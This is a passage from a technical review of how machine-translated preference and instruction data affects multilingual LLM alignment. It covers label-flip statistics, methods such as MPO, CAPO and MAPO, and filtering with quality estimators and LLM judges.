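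| Readers have different norms | Both translations are accurate, but readers expect formal thanks to an older neighbour | Perhaps not |

The "factories" mistake is most likely if the system translates A without the prompt, which mentions watering. In the second row, the system improved B by replacing memo language with ordinary thanks. Translators tend to prefer conventional wording, so a translation can be more natural than the original and still make the label useless.

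When neither response is clearly better, training still teaches the model to prefer one. The model can learn this preference only from the differences that remain, and the most obvious one in this pair is that A is longer.

Tone is easy to lose in translation. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025) compared a method designed to preserve style with a prompt that asked the model to preserve it. Bilingual annotators chose the method's translation 61% of the time for politeness and 63% for formality. Developers can therefore probably do better than adding "keep the tone" to a translation prompt.

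Some pairs fail because the task does not translate. For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated English preference pairs into 23 languages to test reward models, and removed such pairs. In one pair, the task is to give two rhymes for "moon". The preferred response is "Soon, Loon", while the rejected one lists four words, including "Clone" and "Tune". In Norwegian, *snart* ("soon") and *lom* ("loon") do not rhyme with *måne* ("moon"), so both responses fail. The preferred one may still be slightly better, but only because it gives two words, as requested.

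### How much harm wrong labels do

Suppose speakers of the target language would prefer A with probability p, and a share ε of the labels is wrong at random. A label favours A if speakers prefer A and the label is right, or if they prefer B and the label is wrong. The probability of seeing a label for A is therefore

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward between A and B is the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). The table assumes a true preference for A of 0.9. To measure a preference between closely matched responses with the same precision, a developer needs to multiply the number of labels by the factor in the last column, 1/(1 − 2ε)².

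| Share of wrong labels, ε | Observed preference for A | Implied reward gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 × |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 × |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 × |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 × |

These figures are illustrative. Random errors weaken the preference but do not reverse it if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A large model may also memorise individual wrong labels, an effect the formula does not include.

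Translation errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because close pairs flip more easily. Let d be the difference in quality between A and B in English. Suppose translation lowers the quality of each response by a random amount, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The difference between two such amounts has a standard deviation of σ√2. The label becomes false if A loses at least d more than B does, which has the probability

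$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. These values are again illustrative.

| Quality gap in English, d | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 8% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 36% | 43% |

When σ is 0.5, translation flips the label on 8% of pairs with a gap of 1 but 36% of pairs with a gap of 0.25. Translation should therefore reverse far fewer labels in a dataset that contrasts good responses with obviously bad ones than in one that contrasts responses with slight differences in tone or helpfulness.

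The average amount of damage is not in the formula because a loss common to both responses cancels out. Zhang and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that CroCo needs only correct rankings, not correct scores. Assuming independence is pessimistic because the same system translates both responses and may make the same mistakes in each. If the two amounts of damage have a correlation of 0.5, the flip rate at σ = 0.5 falls from 8% to 2% for a gap of 1, but only from 36% to 31% for a gap of 0.25.

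#### Errors that favour one side

Translation may damage one kind of response more than another. Jokes and idioms, for example, are harder to translate than plain statements. If the better response loses b more than the other on average, the probability of a flip becomes

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d-b}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

When σ and b are both 0.5, the preference label flips for 24% of pairs with a gap of 1 and 64% of pairs with a gap of 0.25. Most labels on the closer pairs are wrong, so collecting more of them reinforces the error.

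One-sided label errors can do more harm than a larger number of random ones. Suppose there are 100 translated pairs, each with an idiomatic response and a plain one, and speakers prefer the plain response in 60 of them because the idioms have translated badly. If 30 labels are wrong at random, about 54 still favour the plain response, so the model learns the right preference, though weakly. If only 18 labels are wrong, but all were copied from English pairs in which the idiomatic response was better, just 42 favour the plain response. The model then learns to prefer the idiomatic response, even when its idioms have translated badly.

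Methods for training on noisy labels often assume random errors. One of them, rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

L(y_w, y_l) is the DPO loss with the label as given, and L(y_l, y_w) is the loss with the label reversed. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the corrected loss equals, on average, the DPO loss on correct labels. The correction fails if the errors depend on what the responses contain.

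*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares rDPO and similar methods on English datasets with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. This is a useful test of resistance to noise, but flipping a fixed share of labels does not simulate translation well.

### What native speakers preferred

Gureja and colleagues measured how often native speakers agree with preference labels copied from English. They used Google Translate to translate RewardBench, an English set of 2,985 pairs with human-checked labels. For a sample of the translated prompts, native speakers of three languages chose the better of two responses, shown in random order. The researchers compared these choices with the English labels before and after refining the dataset.

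| Language | Agreement before refinement | Agreement after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1% | 94.2% |
| Indonesian | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Spanish | 80.0% | 98.0% |

Before refinement, speakers disagreed with 13% to 20% of the labels. Translation probably damaged fewer labels than that. According to Gureja and colleagues, most disagreements arose because an annotator chose a helpful but harmful response over a safe refusal. English speakers might have done the same, but the study gives no comparable figure for them.

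The later agreement figures are probably too high. The researchers removed pairs that translated badly, about 4% of the original set, which left 2,869 pairs per language. They also discussed disagreements with the annotators and updated some labels. These changes would have raised agreement even if the remaining translations were no better than before.

The paper also gives examples of Indonesian speakers' preferences that differ from a reference, which it inconsistently describes as the English label in one place and a reward model in another. One prompt asks what happens if someone deliberately takes a lot of sleeping pills. One response refuses to answer, and the other warns of serious complications and death. People can disagree about this pair in any language, so it is weak evidence that translation or Indonesian culture changed the preference.

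Better translation may keep more preference labels correct. Reward models' agreement with the English labels was 1 to 3 points higher when Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate instead of a 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB model. But agreement may also have risen because the better translations were easier for the models to process.

All three languages have a fair amount of digital text. No one seems to have made a comparable measurement for a language such as Livonian or Komi, where translation errors are much more common.

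### Safety preferences in Bengali and Swahili

Safety data should be one of the easier cases, because a refusal is usable even if it is clumsily translated. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether translated safety preferences could make models refuse harmful requests in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. It classes Bengali and Swahili as low-resource, although each has tens of millions of speakers.

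The preference data started from 100 harmful English prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote a refusal, which became the preferred response, and a harmful answer from an existing dataset became the rejected one. Google Translate then translated the prompts and both responses, which gave 700 pairs including the English originals.

Their method, Multilingual Reward Gap Optimization (MPO), starts from a measure of how strongly a model favours the safe response:

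$$RG = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Here y_w is the refusal and y_l the harmful response. Dividing by the number of tokens stops the length of a response from dominating the result. Before training, the average gap in Llama 3.1 8B was 1.58 in English, 0.05 in Swahili and 0.04 in Bengali. MPO trains the model to make the gap in each translated pair match the gap in its English original:

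$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\beta\,RG_{\text{target}} - RG_{\text{English}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - h_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert^2\big]$$

A frozen copy of the original model supplies the English gap, and β is a scaling factor. The last term keeps h, the model's internal representation of the English prompt, close to its original value, h_ref. DPO, by contrast, has no target and always rewards a wider gap.

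The table shows results for Llama 3.1 on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests that native speakers translated from English. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model failed to refuse properly. The average covers English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference term, was the best of the alternatives.

| Training | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
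|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| SFT | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| rDPO | 50.8% | 56.8% | 33.3% |
| ORPO | 18.7% | 21.3% | 11.5% |
| MPO | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

MPO also had the lowest average failure rate for Gemma 2 (6.8%, down from 11.0%) and Qwen 2.5 (30.3%, down from 37.6%). Qwen still failed on 92.4% of the Swahili requests. The test counts irrelevant answers as failures, and Qwen's Swahili is so weak that it often gives them, so the figure does not mean that it usually helps with harmful requests.

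Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama on pairs translated by three versions of NLLB (600 million, 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion parameters) to test the effect of translation quality. MPO gave the safest model with all three, while results from the other methods varied considerably.

#### Were the labels the problem?

Zhao and colleagues attribute the other methods' difficulties to noisy translated data. Wrong labels are unlikely to be the main cause, because the quality gap between a refusal and a harmful answer is wide. This may also explain why rDPO did so badly, since correcting for flipped labels helps little if few labels have flipped.

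Another of their experiments, in which the model itself translated the English preference pairs, supports the same conclusion. After training on these pairs with a variant of DPO, Llama failed on 80.0% of the Bengali requests and 81.3% of the Swahili ones. After MPO on data produced the same way, it failed on 8.9% and 11.1%. MPO also depends on the copied labels to decide which response to favour, so most of the labels must have been right. Something else made the DPO variant fail, perhaps garbled wording or unsuitable training settings.

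The individual English gaps may matter less than Zhao and colleagues suggest, though they conclude that these gaps are a better guide than a constant. When they replaced each pair's gap with the constant 1.58, the average attack success rate was 5.1%, slightly better than MPO's 6.0%, and the model's score on a test of general conversation was only slightly lower (5.17 against 5.25 out of 10). These figures suggest that most of the benefit comes from having any sensible target.

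MPO cannot detect false labels, so if translation reversed which response in a pair was better, MPO would train the model to prefer the worse one by the English margin. This risk is small for refusals but much larger for preferences about style.

The results are still encouraging for alignment, because 100 translated pairs per language made Llama much safer in Bengali and Swahili. The general conversation score rose slightly from 5.17, so training did not visibly harm the model's usefulness. However, none of the tests was designed to measure whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

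### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

If some labels are unreliable, training could give them less weight. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses translation to help set the weights of English preference pairs. It translates only the prompt into Chinese and back, leaving both responses unchanged, on the assumption that this largely preserves which response is better.

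Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025), in *CAPO*, instead use the model's own confidence. Confidence-Aware Preference Optimization (CAPO) removes DPO's reference model and adds a ratio to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CAPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\,(s_w - s_l) + \alpha\,\frac{s_w}{s_l}\right)\right]$$

Here s_w and s_l are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected response, and α, which the researchers set to 2, controls how much influence the ratio has. They say the ratio grows when the model gives the preferred response a clearly higher probability, so clear pairs affect training more than uncertain ones.

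The printed formula does not behave this way, because log-probabilities are negative. If the log-probabilities are −20 for the preferred response and −40 for the rejected one, the model clearly favours the preferred response, but the ratio is only 0.5. If the two values are swapped, so that the model favours the rejected response, the ratio is 2.

The term could still make training more resistant to wrong labels. With β at 0.1, as in the paper, a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label would have a loss of 2.13 without the ratio and 0.13 with it. Labels that contradict the model have much less influence, which helps if they are wrong but makes the model harder to correct if they are right.

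Pokharel and colleagues trained with CAPO on English sentences, each with a raw machine translation and a version corrected by a human editor. The corrected version was always the preferred response. They used 100 examples for each of eight languages (Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, German, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese), none of which is low-resource. They did not test CAPO on translated preference pairs.

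An editor's corrections are a sensible source of preference labels, because the editor works in the target language. In one pair, the rejected German sentence leaves "turncoat" in English, while the editor's version has *Verräter* ("traitor"). The untuned Llama model and, narrowly, the DPO model favoured the sentence with "turncoat", while the CAPO model favoured the correction. But in one of the two pairs the paper prints to illustrate its data, the preferred and rejected responses are the same German sentence, so the pair cannot teach a preference. The editor presumably changed nothing.

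On a conversation test in seven languages, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, CAPO averaged 7.40 out of 10, compared with 7.09 for DPO and 7.03 for the original Llama model. The test had only 80 prompts per language, and DPO scored higher than CAPO in English. CAPO may therefore be a modest improvement on DPO, but the experiment provides no evidence of how well CAPO handles labels that translation has made false.

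### Labelling the pairs after translation

Developers can avoid copied labels by judging the responses in the target language. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* does this, using about 50,000 English prompts translated into 22 languages with NLLB. For each prompt, it pairs a translated response with one written directly in the target language. Cohere's Command model wrote the first in English before it was translated. Command R+, a newer Cohere model with better multilingual training, wrote the second. A reward model then ranked the two.

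The reward model ranked the translated response lower 91% of the time. The researchers intended this, because they wanted training to steer the model away from translationese. But the two responses also came from different models, and Command R+ may have written better answers, so the 91% figure does not measure how much translation lowers quality.

It also makes the reward model's accuracy hard to judge. In a separate check on responses from the same two models, the reward model agreed with GPT-4-Turbo on 87.3% of pairs across 23 languages, about the same as in English. If Command R+ won about as often in that check, always choosing its response would have agreed with GPT-4-Turbo about as often as the reward model did.

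The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 model on this data and compared its answers with the original model's, again using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With the same total number of prompts, DPO on pairs in all 23 languages won 47.0% of comparisons and lost 37.1%, while DPO on English pairs alone won 43.3% and lost 40.6%. On-policy training with prompts in five languages did best, winning 54.4% and losing 35.8%. They did not compare against pairs in which both responses were translations, so the results don't establish whether mixed pairs are better than fully translated ones. The judge also assessed overall quality, not whether the wording was natural.

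To train Tower+, Rei and colleagues similarly used a reward model to choose the best and worst responses from candidates that included Tower+'s own. But new labels have biases too. They noticed that reward models built on Gemma 2 tended to give higher scores to responses from Gemma 2 models. More data would not remove this bias because it is systematic. Okapi's labels were also new, but ChatGPT based them on English translations of the responses.

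#### Using English answers as a guide

For mathematics, She, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *MAPO*, used English answers to rank responses in other languages without translating any labels. Their method, Multilingual-Alignment-as-Preference Optimization (MAPO), works as follows:

1. The model solves a problem in English and writes several solutions to the same problem in, say, Swahili.
2. A translation model calculates how probable the English solution would be as a translation of each Swahili one.
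3. The Swahili solutions with higher probabilities become the preferred responses, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs.

In one of the paper's examples, 182 students want mashed potatoes on the menu, and 166 more students than that want bacon. The model's English solution adds the numbers and gets 348. Its Chinese solution subtracts them and gets 16, so the English solution is a very unlikely translation of the Chinese one. After training, the model added the numbers in its Chinese solution too.

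She et al. used about 1,700 problems, translated into nine languages, and repeated the process three times. The table shows accuracy on a different set of problems for MathOctopus 7B, a mathematics model already fine-tuned on translated solutions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on its own solutions that reached the correct answer.

| Language | Before | SFT on its own correct solutions | MAPO |
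|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 27.7% | 37.9% | 48.8% |
| Swahili | 39.4% | 46.4% | 56.0% |
| Thai | 35.9% | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Average of ten languages | 41.2% | 48.7% | 57.4% |

Gains on MGSM were much smaller. The average rose from 39.5% to 41.6%, and accuracy in English fell from 52.0% to 45.6%. The choice of translation model made little difference. With each of three translation systems, one round of MAPO raised the average accuracy of a stronger model from 53.0% to between 59.9% and 61.4%.

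MAPO's score measures agreement with the model's English solution, not correctness. Before training, MathOctopus solved only 46.9% of English problems similar to those used for MAPO, so many of the English solutions it learned to match were probably wrong. MathOctopus still improved, perhaps because a sound English method is easier to match consistently than a mistaken one.

The same score would be risky for open-ended writing because it is likely to favor answers that follow the English word for word and may penalize idiomatic answers that put the point differently. MAPO could then teach a model translationese, although She and colleagues did not test this.

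*Translate-R1* (2026) addresses a related problem in languages for which LLM judges are unreliable. It trains models on translated problems whose correct answers must stay valid, so it translates each problem back into English and has a judge decide whether the two English versions are the same. This method suits problems with a definite answer. In the pair about watering plants, back-translation would probably reveal the "factories" error, but it could not show whether a Javanese neighbour would find the thanks polite.

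## How much of the damage can filtering remove?

Developers who translate whole datasets usually rely on filters to delete the worst records. Suppose 20% of 100,000 translated records are flawed, and a filter catches 60% of these but also discards 10% of the sound ones. It removes 12,000 flawed records and 8,000 sound ones, leaving 80,000 records, of which 10% are flawed. The filter has halved the share of flawed records but removed a fifth of the data.

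In general, if a share f of the records is flawed, and the filter removes a share c of the flawed records and d of the sound ones, the flawed share afterwards is

$$f' = \frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c) + (1-f)(1-d)}$$

The table applies the same filter to datasets of different quality.

| Flawed before filtering | Records left out of 100,000 | Flawed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80,000 | 10% |
| 30% | 75,000 | 16% |
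| 50% | 65,000 | 31% |
| 95% | 42,500 | 89% |

The second row resembles Google's translations of Alpaca into five low-resource languages, which had an average error rate of around 30% according to a 2024 study by Lai, Mesgar and Fraser, cited by Liu and colleagues. The third row resembles the Livonian data, where a fluent speaker rejected 35% or 55% of the records, depending on the translation system.

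The last row represents translationese, which can leave traces in nearly every record. Even a filter that detected it this well would remove more than half of the data, and 89% of the remaining records would still contain it. Most filters can't detect it, so the share of records containing it stays about the same after filtering.

### Checks that cost almost nothing

Language identification uses a text's character sequences to estimate its language. In *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data*, Vajda, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2025) applied a 176-language classifier to translations from English into Slovene, which has about two million speakers and a fair amount of text. Output in the wrong language was the most significant fault they found. They also treated a translation as cut short if it had fewer than half as many characters as its source, and looked for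 unwanted openings such as "Slovene translation:".

They used these checks to retrain the translation system, not to filter instruction data. They used DPO to train the system to favor clean translations over faulty ones, and translations that a quality estimator scored higher over those it scored lower. The system's rate of language and formatting errors on Wikipedia articles fell from 12% to 0.8%. Where a developer can retrain the translation system, doing so is better than filtering because it discards no records.

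Each check has limits. A classifier that covers 176 languages leaves out most of the world's languages, and it can only label text in a missing language as one of the 176. It may also confuse closely related varieties, such as Egyptian Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic. A length check misses a single dropped sentence in a long response. Its threshold also has to suit the language, because a complete Chinese translation has far fewer characters than its English source.

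Software can find untranslated text by measuring how much a translation overlaps with its source, as Purason and colleagues did with their BLEU limit of 70. However, a record with half its sentences untranslated would probably score around 50 and pass, while a sound record that is mostly program code might score above 70 and be rejected.

These checks seem to contribute little on their own. *A Recipe of Parallel Corpora Exploitation for Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) tested several filters on 10,000 sentence pairs used to train the language model BLOOM to translate. Language identification improved the average result by only 0.1%, and removing short sentences made it slightly worse. Filtering by quality estimation helped noticeably, but even training on the unfiltered pairs improved the model.

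None of these checks would catch the invented Norwegian record in which the instruction is about wildlife and the caption is about a bat for ball games, because the record is in Norwegian, complete and fully translated.

### Comparing meanings

A sentence-embedding model turns a sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives sentences with similar meanings similar vectors even if they are in different languages. A filter can compare the source vector **s** with the translation vector **t** by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

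$$\cos(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{t}) = \frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{s}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert}$$

A similarity score near 1 suggests that the source and its translation match in meaning, and the developer discards pairs that score below a chosen threshold. This should catch a translation of the wrong sentence, or one that leaves out most of the content. It is less suited to catching awkward wording, which changes the meaning little. Its accuracy also depends on how well the embedding model represents the language.

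A round-trip check instead compares the original English with a version translated into the other language and back. *CulFiT* (2025) describes doing this for records about different cultures, using the same model in both directions. This can hide errors. If the model mistranslates "purse" as a Komi word with another meaning, it may translate that word back as "purse", and the English versions will match.

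### Quality estimation

Quality estimators also work from the source and the translation, but they learn from human ratings which differences matter. Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, describe how COMET, a widely used family of estimators, learns from each rated translation:

1. A person rates the translation from 0 to 100.
2. An encoder, a network already trained on a large amount of text, turns the source and the translation into vectors **s** and **t**.
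3. Software joins these vectors, their absolute difference and their element-by-element product into one long vector.
4. A small network turns the long vector into a predicted score.
5. Training adjusts both networks to bring the prediction closer to the person's rating.

Over N rated translations, training minimises the mean squared error:

$$\hat{y} = f\big([\mathbf{s};\,\mathbf{t};\,|\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{t}|;\,\mathbf{s}\odot\mathbf{t}]\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

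Here ŷ is the predicted score, y is the human rating on the same scale, f is the small network, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. COMETKiwi, the model in this family that developers most often use as a filter, gives scores from 0 to 1. Google's MetricX predicts a penalty from 0 to 25, so lower is better.

Scores for individual sentences can be very noisy. Züfle and colleagues trained a standard COMET model on about 600,000 ratings from WMT, an annual machine translation conference. On translations from 2024, its scores had an average correlation of 0.105 with human ratings across eleven language pairs, most of them well resourced. Giving the model a second translation of the same sentence raised the correlation to 0.160. A developer who translates with two systems could therefore get somewhat more accurate scores, although the published COMETKiwi may be more accurate than the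 model in this experiment.

*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) compared COMETKiwi with five embedding models on 1,850 examples in English and Greek, a language with ample text. Each example has a correct translation and one with an error, and the correct one should score higher. COMETKiwi got 94.5% of the examples right, more than any of the embedding models. But it got only 72% right when the errors were in dates and times, while the embedding models got 93% to 100%. Using COMETKiwi with an embedding model could therefore catch more errors than using either alone.

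This test is easier than filtering, because a filter scores only one translation and compares that score with a fixed threshold. COMETKiwi's median margin between the correct and the faulty translation was 0.044. Vajda and colleagues ignored differences of 0.05 or less between two translations of the same text because they might be noise. By that standard, more than half of the Greek margins would be ignored.

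Errors are harder to detect in long records. *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (2026) notes that users can average COMETKiwi's sentence scores into a document score. If 19 sentences score 0.85 and one badly mistranslated sentence scores 0.30, the average is still 0.82. Discarding a record when its worst sentence scores too low avoids this problem, but removes more long records by mistake. Neither method checks whether the response still answers the instruction.

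#### Languages without human ratings

An estimator's encoder may have been trained on a good deal of text in a language for which the estimator has no human ratings. *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs* (2025) points out that COMETKiwi's encoder had been trained on all the low-resource languages the paper covers, but its human ratings, which came from WMT tasks between 2017 and 2020, included none of them. The estimator may therefore capture what a sentence is about without having learned which mistakes speakers of that language find serious.

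COMETKiwi's scores tend to be lower for low-resource languages. *NiuTrans.LMT* (2025) found this in its own collection of translated sentences and suggests that the translations may really be worse, or that COMETKiwi may be biased against languages that were rare in its training data. The scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. A single threshold for all languages would therefore remove more data from low-resource languages, perhaps unfairly. Keeping the highest-scoring half in each language avoids this, but that half may still be poor if the translations are very poor overall.

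Non-standard spelling is another problem. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Aepli and colleagues, which found that COMETKiwi handles dialect spelling poorly and favours standardised text. A filter might therefore discard authentic Bavarian spellings and keep text closer to Standard German. Unfamiliar content can also mislead estimators. *LocQE* (2026) gives examples of problems that COMETKiwi misses in text from software and similar products adapted for local markets. Instruction data may cause similar difficulties because it includes code, lists and word games.

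#### Estimators for African languages

AfriCOMET (2024) and SSA-COMET (2025) are translation quality estimators built specifically for African languages. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (Gritta, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) compared both with MetricX as filters for translations from English into 19 Sub-Saharan African languages, including Hausa, Wolof and Zulu.

They began with more than 135 million machine-translated sentence pairs. Each estimator selected the best 2 million for each language, and the researchers fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection. They also tested a combined score, which first converts each estimator's score x into

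$$z = \frac{0.6745\,(x - \tilde{x})}{\mathrm{MAD}}$$

Here x̃ is the median score of human translations in the same direction, and MAD is the median distance of their scores from x̃. If human translations into Zulu had a median of 0.60 and a MAD of 0.05, a score of 0.70 would become a z value of about 1.35. The sign is reversed for MetricX because lower MetricX scores are better. The combined score is the average of the three z values.

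The table shows how much better each model translated than one trained on randomly selected pairs. The four columns are different measures of translation quality against a human reference, and positive numbers are improvements in all of them.

| Filter | chrF++ | MetricX | SSA-COMET | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriCOMET | 0 | +4.5% | +3.0% | +0.8% |
| MetricX | −0.16% | +13.3% | +2.3% | +0.3% |
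| SSA-COMET | +1.22% | +5.8% | +4.9% | +0.9% |
| Combined score | +0.73% | +9.6% | +4.3% | +1.1% |

No single estimator was best on every measure, and SSA-COMET and MetricX each gave the best results when judged by their own scores. Gritta and colleagues call the overall effect moderate and suggest that the translations were already good before filtering. The most informative measure is chrF++, because it compares characters and words with a human translation and played no part in the filtering. The largest chrF++ gain was 1.22%. Filtering with MetricX improved the MetricX score by 13.3% but did not improve chrF++.

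*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) warns about this circularity, in which a model may learn to produce whatever the filter's estimator rewards, whether or not people like it. For English-German and English-Chinese, three filters each selected 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. Their selections were largely different, so the filters were clearly not measuring the same thing.

Another result from the African experiment shows why an independent measure matters. Estimators give different scores if the developer swaps the source and the translation. Filtering with the two swapped made the trained model 12% worse on MetricX but barely changed its chrF++ score (+0.1%). Gritta and colleagues recommend scoring in the direction of training. This takes no extra work, but the benefit may be smaller than the MetricX result suggests.

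The estimators also scored the filtered machine translations higher than human translations. The finished models' scores suggest that translation for African languages still lags behind translation for European or Asian languages, so the high estimates may not mean that the machine translations are excellent. The researchers call for human evaluation and note that the estimators had training data for only some of the 19 languages.

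Filtering did reduce the computing needed for training. With much noisier sentence pairs, collected from public sources, filtering cut the training data by 96%, from 44.93 billion tokens to 1.76 billion, and the resulting model did about as well as one trained on all the data.

These models learned to translate rather than to follow instructions, and a mistranslated pair gives a translation model a wrong answer to the exact task it is learning. *ReMova* (2026), a study of English–Belarusian translation, found that noisy pairs can do more harm than good. On conversational text, a Gemma model that saw three examples in its prompt scored 32.5 BLEU. Fine-tuning on unfiltered pairs lowered this to 31.6, while fine-tuning on cleaned pairs raised it to 34.7. Filtering may matter less for instruction data, because a mistranslated record can still teach a model to answer the question and stop.

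### LLM judges

An LLM judge can evaluate a whole record, including whether the response still fits the instruction. It could flag a wildlife caption that describes sports equipment, or a spelling exercise with no mistake to correct.

Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, measured the effect of such a filter on the trained model. They worked on Hindi, which they call low-resource, although it has hundreds of millions of speakers and ample text and lacks mainly instruction and preference data. They translated 200,000 English instruction records and 200,000 preference records with Google's service, and again with Llama 3.1 405B. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia then filtered the results in two steps:

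1. It compared each translation with the English and rated its fluency, accuracy, idiomatic wording, terminology and formatting from 1 to 5. Only translations with full marks survived.
2. It read the Hindi prompt and response together and rated how helpful, correct, coherent, complex and concise the response was.

The filter discarded about half of the data. The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model with SFT and DPO on English data plus either the filtered or the unfiltered Hindi data. Each cell lists the result with filtered data first.

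| Test | Llama translations | Google translations |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (1 to 5) | 4.37 / 4.39 | 4.37 / 4.24 |
| Mathematics | 43.4% / 44.3% | 43.4% / 43.6% |
| Following precise instructions | 55.5% / 57.1% | 55.7% / 58.8% |
| Difficult conversations (1 to 10) | 4.97 / 4.51 | 4.62 / 5.01 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 4.50 / 4.50 | 4.39 / 4.42 |

The unfiltered data did better in seven of the ten comparisons and the filtered data in two. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. In the conversation test, filtering helped with one translation system and hurt with the other, but the test had only 40 prompts. The fluency result is the most informative because the model that chose the records also graded fluency. That should have favoured the filtered data, yet filtering brought no improvement.

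Paul and colleagues conclude that filtering makes training more efficient because the filtered half of the data does as well as all of it. However, they did not test a random half, which might have done equally well. In a separate experiment with SFT alone, results stopped improving at around 60,000 Hindi records, so many of the discarded records may have been redundant rather than harmful. The English training data may also have made up for some of the faults in the Hindi data.

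The filter's instructions are also flawed, because the judge must give a 0 for any category that does not apply, such as terminology in a text without technical terms. If the researchers applied the rule about full marks literally, they discarded sound records just because the text contained no technical terms.

The second step could also reduce safety by removing refusals. Its highest mark for helpfulness goes to a response that fully addresses the query with "clear, actionable information", which a refusal does not do. About 5% of the data was unsafe material, included to teach the model to refuse, and the paper does not report separately how much of it remained after filtering. The filter also does not directly check preference labels, because the judge is not instructed to decide which of two translated responses is better. A developer who filters alignment data should count the refusals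 before and after filtering, and have the judge compare the two responses in each pair.

Judges also have biases, and a judge that favours translated-sounding text would keep the very records that a developer wants to remove.

### Quality, quantity and variety

A strict filter removes some kinds of record more than others. Suppose half of a dataset's records have 5 sentences and half have 40, and each sentence has a 2% chance of a serious error. About 90% of the short records would be free of serious errors, but only 45% of the long ones. A filter that removed all the flawed records and only the flawed records would cut the share of long records from a half to a third. Poems, word games and code would probably become rarer too, because they are hard to translate.

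Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *M-DaQ*, tried to select translated records for both quality and variety. They started with a model that scores quality, which they trained on Alpaca records in 18 languages, each with the original translated response and an expert's revision. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(\lVert \mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{v}_p\rVert - \lVert \mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{v}_n\rVert + \epsilon,\; 0\big)$$

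Here **v**_i, **v**_p and **v**_n are the vectors for the instruction, the revised response and the original response. The loss is zero when the revised response is closer to the instruction than the original by at least the margin ε. The model learns to give high scores to responses that resemble the experts' revisions, which also tended to be fuller than the originals.

The M-DaQ method first selects the records with the highest scores. It then sorts the dataset into clusters of similar records and adds the best record from each cluster not yet represented. In the standard setting, it selects six records for quality for every one it adds for variety, so a set of 1,000 would contain about 857 records chosen for quality and 143 for variety.

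Zhao and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model trained on selected records with one trained on all 52,000. An LLM judge gave the first model an average win rate of 60% to 63% across 18 languages, depending on the test. Human experts gave it 78% to 85% in six languages, none of which is low-resource. These rates count ties as wins, so at 60% the model lost 40% of the comparisons and may have won fewer than 40% outright. The human ratings are stronger evidence because the model lost only 15% to 22% of those comparisons.

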